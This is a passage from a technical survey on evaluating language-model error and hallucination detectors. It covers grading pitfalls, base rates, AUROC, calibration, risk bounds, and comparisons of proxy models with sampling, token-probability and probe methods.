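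Systematic grading errors can make a detector look better than it is. Many researchers have graded answers with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with grades from GPT-4o-mini. When Mistral 7B's perplexity was used to detect the model's errors on Natural Questions, the AUROC was 0.85 with ROUGE grades and 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the higher score gives a drop of 31%.

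Answer length is one likely cause. ROUGE favors short answers, and many uncertainty scores also depend on length, so the two can agree for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), answer length alone was a competitive detector when answers were graded by word overlap, but it ranked last when a language model graded them.

Language models are better graders, but they tend to be strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model's grades with human grades on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The two agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In another 10.8%, the model rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. The base rate of error was therefore 37.9% by the model's grades and 28.0% by the human grades.

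A model judge may also ignore the answer key when it conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the new key. With random replacements on science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. A similar conflict arises in practice when a fact has changed since the judge's training. On a question set that includes such changing facts, plausible replacements lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.3.

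Feng and colleagues reduced these errors by giving the judge facts from Wikipedia in addition to the answer key. The search used only the question, so the answer could not influence which facts the judge saw. They compared their grader, FactForm, with older methods on answers from five question-answering systems. Each grader scored each answer from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
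|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Answer contains the reference | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Model judge with answer key | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| FactForm | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Some judges can also reply that they cannot grade an answer. In earlier tests by Feng and colleagues, 79% to 89% of the answers that received this reply were right, so leaving these answers out would overstate the base rate of error.

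Whatever the grading method, a person should check a sample of the results, starting with answers marked wrong. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a reviewer checked 150 graded responses and found that exact matching had marked 40 correct answers wrong but had made no mistakes among the 64 it marked right. The sample should also include cases where the detector and the grade agree, because otherwise every correction would favor the detector.

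### Counting the larger model's refusals

The larger model sometimes refuses to answer, and researchers disagree on how to count refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026) groups them with correct answers.

Suppose the larger model gives 600 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and refuses 200 questions. A detector that flags only the refusals has an AUROC of 0.75 if refusals count as errors and 0.38 if they count as correct, even though it cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Leaving refusals out of the detector's test and reporting how often they occur is clearer.

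### The same detector at two error rates

Suppose a detector catches 70% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. The table shows what happens with 1,000 answers at two base rates of error.

| | 5% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 35 of 50 | 210 of 300 |
| Right answers flagged | 190 of 950 | 140 of 700 |
| Total flags | 225 | 350 |
| Recall (wrong answers flagged) | 70% | 70% |
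| Precision (flags that are correct) | 16% | 60% |
| Coverage | 77.5% | 65% |
| Risk | 1.9% | 13.8% |

*Risk* is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 5% of all answers are wrong, the detector reduces risk to 1.9%, but about five in six flags are false alarms. If 30% of all answers are wrong, most flags are correct, but about one in seven accepted answers is still wrong.

A precision figure from a published test therefore applies only at that test's base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of wrong answers flagged and *f* the share of right answers flagged, a developer can recalculate both measures for another base rate:

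$$\text{precision} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{b(1-t)}{b(1-t) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

This assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same, which they may not if the errors become harder to detect.

None of these measures is enough on its own. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags a single obvious error has perfect precision. A detector can also achieve low risk by accepting almost no answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, one filter had a risk of zero on 2,000 trivia questions at its stricter setting because it accepted only two answers.

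### The coverage-accuracy curve

A *coverage-accuracy curve* shows the trade-off by plotting the accuracy of the accepted answers at each level of coverage. The AUC that Shrivastava and colleagues report is the area under this curve. At 100% coverage, the curve always equals the larger model's overall accuracy. Some papers plot risk instead of accuracy, or the share rejected instead of the share accepted.

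Two kinds of points on the curve are particularly useful. Risk at a fixed coverage shows how many of the unchecked answers will be wrong if, for example, we can check 20% of all answers. Coverage at a fixed risk shows how many answers a user could accept without checking if, for example, at most 5% of them may be wrong. A detector that is better at one point may be worse at another.

The curve can be misleading if the scores take only a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, by Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values on a set of movie-review sentences. Rejecting 23.6% of its predictions gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, a developer would have to reject 39.7%, because no threshold gave a rejection rate between those two.

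Connecting such points with straight lines gives the method credit for thresholds that don't exist. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence measures by the area under the curve. The frequency of the most common answer in repeated samples ranked first when the points were connected with straight lines (0.81) and last when they were connected with steps (0.68).

### How AUROC can conceal failures

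Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ greatly in the lowest risk they can reach. Suppose the larger model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Detector A ranks 150 of the wrong answers as more suspect than every right answer, and the other 50, which are confident errors, as less suspect than every right answer. Detector B ranks 600 right answers as the least suspect, then all 200 wrong ones, then the remaining 200 right ones.

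Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.75, but only detector B would let a user accept 600 answers without an error. With detector A, the risk is always at least 5.9%, because the accepted answers always include the 50 confident errors.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy, the variation in meaning among repeated answers, had an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions. But many of these answers had almost zero entropy, and no entropy threshold could separate the right ones among them from the wrong ones.

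With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly every answer. When the researchers set a threshold for a stricter target, the actual error rate was well above that target. Combining the scores with a probe's prediction of whether the answer would be right produced lower error rates that stayed closer to the target. However, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest of the three question sets.

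Phillips and colleagues recommend measuring the average gap between the target error rate and the error rate on new questions. Their signals all came from the model that gave the answer, but the measure works equally well for signals from a proxy.

### Calibration error

A threshold is easier to choose if the detector's scores are calibrated. *Expected calibration error* measures how far they are from this ideal. The developer sorts the answers into groups by confidence, usually ten, and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

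$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $B$ is the number of groups, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) shows how much good calibration can differ from good error detection. Shen asked eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer questions from ARC-Challenge (a set of school science questions) and TruthfulQA, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets, even though accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

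Shen then corrected the confidence scores with *Platt scaling*, using 200 graded answers from each set. This method fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into the probability that the answer is right. The table shows the results for three models on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 34% | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.52 |
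| Gemma 3 12B | 89% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Platt scaling made the smallest model almost perfectly calibrated, but the model's confidence was still nearly useless for finding errors. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it changes neither the AUROC nor the coverage-accuracy curve.

*Temperature scaling* can't always achieve good calibration. It makes all confidence scores more or less extreme, but it can't move a score from above 50% to below it. If a model is right 22.4% of the time and its confidence scores are all above 50%, the calibration error must be at least 0.276 (0.5 − 0.224). Qwen2.5-0.5B had this accuracy on TruthfulQA, and its error after temperature scaling was 0.283.

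The highest AUROC was only 0.66, and that was for a model's own errors rather than a larger model's.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to check a right answer. If it is *L* times as bad, the developer should flag every answer whose chance of being wrong is above 1/(1 + *L*). If *L* is 10, the threshold is 1 in 11 (9%). This rule requires calibrated probabilities. With any other score, the developer can count each missed error as *L* and each needless check as 1, then choose the threshold with the lowest total on the answers set aside for this purpose.

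The table shows this for a hypothetical detector with an AUROC of about 0.80. Each total is the loss over 1,000 answers, counting 1 unit for a needless check and 10 for a missed error.

| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Cost, 5% wrong | Cost, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0% | 0% | 500 | 3,000 |
| Strict | 40% | 6% | 357 | 1,842 |
| Medium | 70% | 20% | 340 | 1,040 |
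| Lenient | 90% | 50% | 525 | 650 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 950 | 700 |

The medium threshold costs the least when 5% of answers are wrong, and the lenient one costs the least when 30% are. At 30%, the lenient threshold costs only 7% less than checking every answer, so the detector adds little. The calculation assumes that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error, which is optimistic when the errors are subtle.

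### Bounding the error rate from a small sample

An observed risk of 1.9% does not guarantee that the true risk is that low. If *n* accepted answers in the test set include *e* errors, the *Clopper-Pearson bound* is the value of $R$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{e}\binom{n}{i}R^i(1-R)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If the true risk were higher than $R$, a sample with this few errors would occur less than 5% of the time. In the example with a 5% base rate, 15 of 775 accepted answers were wrong, which gives an upper bound of about 3%. A test one fifth the size, with 3 errors in 155 accepted answers, has the same observed risk but an upper bound of about 5%. To show that the risk is below 1%, a developer needs about 300 accepted answers with no errors.

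The bound is valid only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the grades. If the developer tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best, that one is more likely to look good by chance. Shen corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds. For example, to show a risk below 10% when accepting all 200 answers, a developer could allow 12 errors with one threshold fixed in advance, but only 8 when choosing among 20.

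With this correction, Shen could guarantee a risk below 20% in only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, and a risk below 10% in none.

| Model and question set | Error rate of all answers | Coverage | Risk on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

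On ARC-Challenge, the two models met the target mainly because they were accurate, and their confidence scores contributed little. The threshold made a large difference only on TruthfulQA, where it rejected more than half of the answers.

### PredictaBoard as a worked example

*PredictaBoard* applies several of these measures to assessors that see only the question. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues collected the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and divided the questions into fixed training, validation and test sets. For each language model, they trained 12 assessors by combining four ways of turning the question into numbers with three simple classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

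The benchmark scores each pair by the share of questions it can accept while keeping the error rate at or below 5%, 10% or 20%. It also reports the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, the assessor's AUROC, and its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong).

Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had an AUROC near 0.7. The best pairs accepted a good share of questions at an error rate of 20%, but this share fell sharply at 10%. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the permitted error rate, so a developer who needs an error rate of 5% cannot rely on a ranking made at 20%.

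The researchers also trained small language models to predict whether another model would succeed. They report in a footnote, without giving scores, that these were not competitive with the simpler assessors. This result counts against the idea that a small language model will be a better assessor because it understands the question. It does not apply to a proxy that also reads the answer, since the benchmark does not allow assessors to use the larger model's output.

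PredictaBoard scores the language model and the assessor together because a user needs answers that are both accurate and predictable. A pair with a less accurate model can score higher if that model's failures are easier to predict. However, the score can't show which assessor is better when they are paired with different language models. On MMLU-Pro, the highest-scoring pairs all included language models from the most accurate quarter. A fair comparison tests every detector on the same answers, or subtracts the score a random ranking would get from each detector's score.

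### Pooling easy and hard questions

Combining several datasets into one test can make a useless detector look good, just as combining topics did for the rule that flagged every chemistry answer. That rule had an AUROC of 0.73 overall but 0.5 within each topic.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula for this effect in repeated attempts at the same problems, which also applies to topics and datasets:

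$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which both answers come from the same topic or dataset. For the chemistry rule, $\lambda$ is 0.43 and the AUROC between topics is 0.91. A detector with an AUROC of 0.70 within each topic and 0.60 between them would have a pooled AUROC of 0.64 on the same answers. It would rank below the chemistry rule even though it is better at finding errors within both topics. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) warns of such reversals and does not use pooled AUROC as a main result.

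Differences in task difficulty can greatly inflate a pooled AUROC. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tested predictors of whether an AI agent would fail at a task. A score based only on how often each task ended in failure had a pooled AUROC of 0.95, but it could not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. Predictors that read the agent's actions scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on the pooled data, but only between 0.50 and 0.54 among attempts at the same task.

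### Tuning on the test set

Developers often try several prompts, model layers or scoring formulas and report the best one. If they choose it using the test set, the reported result will be too high. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the best of 20 independent, uninformative scores would have an AUROC of about 0.58 on average.

Using the test set to make even one choice can inflate a detector's results when the test is small. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, uses the full test set to decide whether a high value of each score indicates a right or a wrong answer. Its test sets range from 1,966 examples to only 33. With the direction chosen this way, a useless score's AUROC can never fall below 0.5, and on 33 examples, about half of them wrong, it would average about 0.58.

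A confidence interval shows how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions. One common method, the *bootstrap*, draws many new samples from the test set with replacement and recalculates the AUROC each time. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), the best detector's interval overlapped with at least one competitor's on all seven datasets. Overlap does not prove that two detectors are equally good, and a more sensitive test would calculate the difference between their AUROCs on each bootstrap sample. But a lead of 0.01 is often too small to show that one detector is better.

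### Thresholds that stop working

A threshold chosen on one set of questions can fail on another. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge that were supposed to keep the risk below 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the limit there, and the risk for Llama 3.1 8B was almost 50%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found a similar problem with a version of Qwen3-14B trained to decide which of the original model's answers to accept. After calibration on TriviaQA, 14.5% of the answers it accepted on new TriviaQA questions were wrong. With the same calibration, 43% of the answers it accepted on Natural Questions were wrong, and refusing every question would have scored better under the paper's scoring rule. Grading by exact match probably inflated both error rates, and correcting some of the grades reduced the score difference on Natural Questions enough that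 it could be due to chance.

An update to the larger model can cause the same problem. Neither study tested this directly, but Shen found that calibration depends heavily on the model. Using one temperature for everything gave a calibration error of 0.157. Using a separate temperature for each question set barely reduced the error, to 0.155, but using one for each combination of model and question set reduced it to 0.072.

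Suppose an update lowers the larger model's error rate from 30% to 5%. If the detector still catches 70% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers, its precision falls from 60% to 16%, and users may start to ignore its flags. The mix of errors may change too. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) points out that a detector's overall score is an average of its scores on different kinds of errors, weighted by how common each kind is. If its AUROC is 0.85 for one kind and 0.55 for another, and the harder kind grows from 20% to 60% of errors, the overall AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.67 even though the detector is unchanged.

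A developer who checks only flagged answers will not notice if the detector starts to miss more errors. Regularly grading a random sample of unflagged answers reveals this. After an update to the larger model, the developer should also use a new set of graded answers to choose the threshold again.

### A checklist for published claims

*PARALLAX* (2026) applies three checks to every AUROC above 0.85. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval should be at least 0.80, the score should fall to about 0.50 when the researchers shuffle the grades, and the detector should beat a simple classifier of the text by at least 0.05. A reader can add these questions:

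- **Models:** Which model wrote the answers, which one judged them, and how accurate is each on the test questions? A result for a stronger judge may not apply to a weaker proxy.
- **Grades:** Who or what graded the answers, how many grades did a person check, and how did the researchers count refusals?
- **Base rate:** What share of the answers was wrong, and what would the precision and risk be at the base rate in the intended use?
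- **Operating point:** How many answers can a user accept at the required error rate, and how wide is the uncertainty around that rate?
- **Datasets:** Does the detector work within each dataset, or only on the combined set?
- **Simple alternatives:** Does it beat answer length and each topic's past error rate?
- **Tuning:** Did the researchers choose the threshold, prompt and direction of the score without using the test set?
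- **Improvement:** Is a reported gain a difference in percentage points or a relative change, and relative to which value?
- **Transfer:** Did the researchers test the same threshold on new topics and on a later version of the larger model?

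## Comparing the proxy with other uncertainty methods

Developers may not need a proxy if they can get a good uncertainty signal from the larger model itself. That signal can come from the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, several of its answers to the same question, or its activations. These sources require different kinds of access, and most of them miss errors the model makes confidently. A second model has some chance of exposing those errors.

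### The larger model's token probabilities

A model computes token probabilities as it writes an answer, so using them requires no extra model calls if the interface returns them. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo, 2025) averaged the entropy of the 15 most likely tokens at each position. It tested this method on answers from four open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81.

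One study compared the entropy score with SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other answers to the same question. With ten extra samples, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.70 to 0.81 and beat the entropy score for only one of the four models. It took at least 10 seconds per question, while the entropy score took less than a millisecond. Calculating the entropy score from more than about ten tokens per position added little in this test, so the 20-token limit on commercial interfaces may not matter much.

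The start of the answer may be enough. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". Their first-token confidence is

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\log K}$$

where $H$ is the entropy over the $K$ = 100 most likely tokens. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. Models A and B from the example about the Second World War, with entropies of 0.38 and 1.08, would score 0.92 and 0.77.

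Gabriel and Wang tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on PopQA and TriviaQA. First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for agreement among ten further samples and 0.70 for stated confidence. Its advantage over sampling was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and question set. Combining first-token confidence with sample agreement raised the AUROC by another 0.02, so the first token provides most, but not all, of the information in the ten samples.

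This is a hard baseline for a proxy to beat because it needs no second model. However, it requires more token probabilities than commercial interfaces usually return, and it misses errors the model makes confidently. The test also covered only short factual answers.

### Stated confidence

Any chat model can add a confidence figure to its answer using only a few extra tokens. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how good these figures are, using 200 private four-option questions put to 15 commercial models. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that are almost impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

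The benchmark uses the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 0.367.

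The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibrated confidence, so it does not directly measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.143 (0.827 × 0.173). Its actual score is lower, so its confidence figures must contain some information about which answers are right.

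In every family, the larger model scored better than the smaller one of the same generation. Part of that difference is due to accuracy, but the result still suggests asking the larger model, rather than the proxy, for its confidence. Flash-Lite, for example, nearly always stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. Shen also found that the stated confidence of small open models was a weak guide to their errors.

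### Asking the same question several times

If a model makes up an answer, it may give a different one next time. *Self-consistency* methods therefore sample several answers with some randomness and measure how well they agree. These methods need only the model's text output, so they work with any model, but each sample takes as much computation as the original answer.

Simple matching of the wording would treat "1941" and "December 1941" as different answers. *Semantic entropy* avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. A small language model judges whether one answer implies another, and two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. Suppose that a model answers the question about the Second World War ten times:

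| Cluster | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | "1941" (3), "December 1941" (2), "In 1941, after Pearl Harbor" (1) | 0.6 |
| 1942 | "1942" (3) | 0.3 |
| 1943 | "1943" (1) | 0.1 |

The entropy formula, applied to clusters instead of tokens, gives

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

Entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to 2.30, when all ten differ. Without clustering, the five different wordings would give 1.50, which overstates the model's uncertainty. Entropy also contains more information than the share of the largest cluster. Clusters of six, one, one, one and one have the same top share of 0.6, but their entropy is 1.23.

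Like token entropy, this measure does not depend on which answer is right, so a model that answered 1942 all ten times would score zero even if 1942 were wrong.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, measured the entropy of five answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Sonnet, but GPT-4o made so few errors that its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. By type of task, the AUROC was 0.96 for formatting instructions, such as listing three colors as JSON, but only 0.68 for school mathematics and 0.66 for multiple choice.

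A better formula for measuring agreement among a model's answers is unlikely to help much. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on graded examples to extract as much information as possible from the pattern of agreement among ten answers. The best existing formulas came close to the network's AUROC for all three models tested. If the network's AUROC is a good estimate of the most that agreement can achieve, further progress requires another source of information, such as a second model.

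### Probes on the larger model's activations

A probe can find signs of error in the larger model's activations that do not appear in its text. The developer needs graded answers to train the probe and access to the larger model's internals, which rules out closed models.

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on activations from the middle layers of three open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. One version reads only the question, so it can warn before the model writes anything. The table shows averages over the three models and four question sets.

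| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 |
| Probe on the question | 0.81 |
| Probe on the question and answer | 0.85 |

The probes had two advantages in this comparison. They were trained on graded answers to the same kind of questions, and their reported results use the best layer for each combination of model and question set. Semantic entropy doesn't use graded answers or require choosing a layer.

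A stricter test used one fixed layer of Qwen2.5-7B and question sets that were not in the training data. Most AUROC values were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the probe read only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it also read the answer. Semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81 for the same model, so the probe that reads the answer probably keeps some of its advantage over semantic entropy, but the question-only probe may not.

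### When wrong tool calls look certain

Probes have a clearer advantage on tool calls. Researchers at Devoteam, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI compared detectors on calls from seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*). They counted a call as wrong if it failed an automatic check against the reference call.

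According to the abstract, token probabilities and agreement among five samples reached an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62 across the seven models. The detailed results for these two signals cover only five models, and the results for two of those fall outside that range.

| Model | Token probabilities | Agreement among five samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.51 |
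| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The values of 0.18 and 0.35 mean that Gemma's answers agreed with each other more on wrong calls than on right ones, and that Phi-4 gave its wrong calls higher probabilities. The paper's table reverses these scores to 0.82 and 0.66, but a developer would need graded examples to know to reverse the signal. The published range is therefore inaccurate, although the results support the conclusion that these signals are unreliable for tool calls.

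Probes on the same models' activations reached 0.85 to 0.97. Unlike the other two signals, the probes were trained on labels, but this cannot explain why drawing five samples gave almost no information for four of the models. A model that fills in a plausible default value will tend to do so every time. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in two commercial agents, whose repeated calls were nearly always identical.

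### Calling a second model when sampling is inconclusive

A second model can add information that repeated samples lack. *SAC3* (2023) had already compared answers from two models, using both the original question and altered versions of it. Xue and colleagues tried to get this benefit without running the second model on every question. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw ten answers from the larger model and measure how much they disagree on average.
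2. Accept the answer if disagreement is low, and flag it if disagreement is high.
3. If disagreement is in between, draw ten answers from the second model and flag the original answer if the two sets differ too much.

The experiments covered 20 pairs of models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the full benefit over sampling alone was about 0.10 in AUROC on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Getting 70% of this benefit required calling the second model on 40% to 49% of questions, and getting 95% required calling it on 72% to 87%.

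In these tests, the second model was as large as or larger than the model it checked. Xue and colleagues also tried weaker second models, such as Llama 2 13B checking Llama 3 70B. Adding a weaker model still improved on sampling alone, but the AUROC rose and then fell as the second model was used on more questions. A weak model helps settle doubtful cases, but it can override good evidence when the larger model's answers already agree.

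They estimate the extra cost, relative to sampling alone, as

$$\frac{p\,N_v}{N_t}$$

where $p$ is the share of questions that go to the second model, and $N_v$ and $N_t$ are the parameter counts of the second model and the model it checks. If a 70B model checks a 7B model on every question, the extra cost is ten times that of the sampling. If a 7B model checks a 70B model, it is only a tenth, and halving the number of calls saves just 5%. With a small proxy, the reason to limit calls is accuracy rather than cost.

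### Adding disagreement between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use an ensemble of similar-sized models from different developers. They convert each answer into an embedding and measure how similar the answers are. If $s_{\text{own}}$ is the average similarity among one model's answers and $s_{\text{cross}}$ is their average similarity to the other models' answers, then

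$$\underbrace{1 - s_{\text{own}}}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{disagreement}} = \underbrace{1 - s_{\text{cross}}}_{\text{total}}$$

Suppose a model repeats a wrong answer, so that $s_{\text{own}}$ is 0.95, while the other models give different answers and $s_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.40. Inconsistency is only 0.05, but disagreement is 0.55 and the total is 0.60. The model's similarity to itself cancels out of the total, so the method in effect replaces self-agreement with agreement between models.

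The main experiment used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and kept the number of samples equal. Self-consistency used ten answers from one model, and the total used two from each of the five. On average, the total did better on all ten tasks. For Mistral 7B, the total's mean AUROC over eight question sets was 0.72, compared with 0.62 for self-consistency, 0.60 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

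The size of this gain depends heavily on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same eight sets, the averages are 0.69 for self-consistency and 0.70 for the total. The samples are also small, at 100 questions per set. Mistral answered 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so its largest gain, from 0.46 to 0.82 on that set, is based on about five wrong answers.

The method works best when a question has one correct answer, because models that answer correctly will agree. On open-ended tasks, models can give different but equally valid answers, which the method counts as disagreement. The method also misses errors that the models share.

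Two further tests are closer to the use of a proxy. On TriviaQA, adding answers from 7B to 9B models still improved on self-consistency when the model under test was Qwen2.5-32B, although both methods tended to score lower as the tested model got larger. Adding a single model with 43% of Mistral 7B's parameters also helped. The added models wrote their own answers in both tests, so the results are evidence for comparing answers, not for having a proxy read them. Scores also improved for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with AUROCs on SimpleQA rising from 0.59 to 0.70 and from 0.53 to 0.58, respectively.

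### Whether to check consistent answers

Xue and colleagues accept answers that the larger model repeats consistently, but Hamidieh and colleagues found that a second model is most informative for these answers. Among the most consistent 5% of answers, the models disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones. The difference was smaller for inconsistent answers.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different goals. Suppose that sampling sorts 1,000 answers as follows:

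| Agreement among samples | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 30 |
| Medium | 250 | 100 |
| Low | 150 | 120 |

Calling the second model only on the medium group resolves the most doubtful cases with 250 calls. But the 30 errors in the first group would go undetected, so 5% of those 600 answers would be wrong however good the second model is. A developer who needs a lower error rate has to check that group too. A small proxy makes this practical, provided it does not raise too many false alarms among the 570 correct answers.

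### What each method costs

The table gives the approximate computation each method requires, as a multiple of the computation needed for one answer from the larger model. These estimates are based on the assumptions that the proxy has a tenth of the larger model's parameters, all answers have the same length, and computation is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Method | Extra cost per question |
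|---|---|
| Token probabilities, or a probe on activations | almost 0 |
| Stated confidence, given with the answer | almost 0 |
| Proxy reads the answer once | 0.1 |
| Proxy writes one answer | 0.1 |
| Proxy writes ten answers | 1 |
| Second answer from the larger model, and two from each of four proxies | 1.8 |
| Ten more answers from the larger model | 10 |
| The same, with ten proxy answers on half of the questions | 10.5 |

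The proxy needs about as much computation to read an answer as to write one, but reading takes less time. The ten samples can also run in parallel, so they increase computation by a larger factor than waiting time.

The gap in compute widens if the larger model reasons at length before answering. For example, it might read a 50-token question, write 2,000 tokens of reasoning and give a 50-token answer. A proxy that reads only the question and the answer uses about 0.005 units of compute, while ten more samples still use 10. Gorbett and Jana group methods by compute in a similar way and place a single reading well below repeated generation.

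### Making the comparison fair

Two methods are comparable only if they score the same answers against the same labels, with the same budget and the same access to graded examples. Scores from different papers rarely meet this standard. Qwen2.5-7B answered 50% of the TriviaQA questions correctly in Hamidieh and colleagues' experiment and 52% in Gabriel and Wang's, but 86% in Bhatnagar and colleagues'. The questions, prompts or grading must have differed, so the papers' AUROCs are not comparable.

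Several of the claims above fail at least one of these conditions:

- **Graded examples:** The probes in *DRIFT* and the tool-call study learned from labels, while the sampling methods they beat did not. Moslonka and colleagues also trained a weighted version of their entropy score, which reached 0.82 to 0.86 on TriviaQA. Their untrained score is the fairer comparison with SelfCheckGPT.
- **Different methods:** Arana and colleagues conclude that grouping answers by meaning adds nothing to simple answer entropy. But their version of semantic entropy groups answers by exact match after standardizing the format, which they acknowledge is functionally the same as their own measure on these tasks.
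- **Equal budgets:** Xue and colleagues add ten answers from a second model to ten from the first, then compare the result with ten from the first alone. A strict test would give the first model the same extra computation, although their estimate of the ceiling suggests that this would help little.

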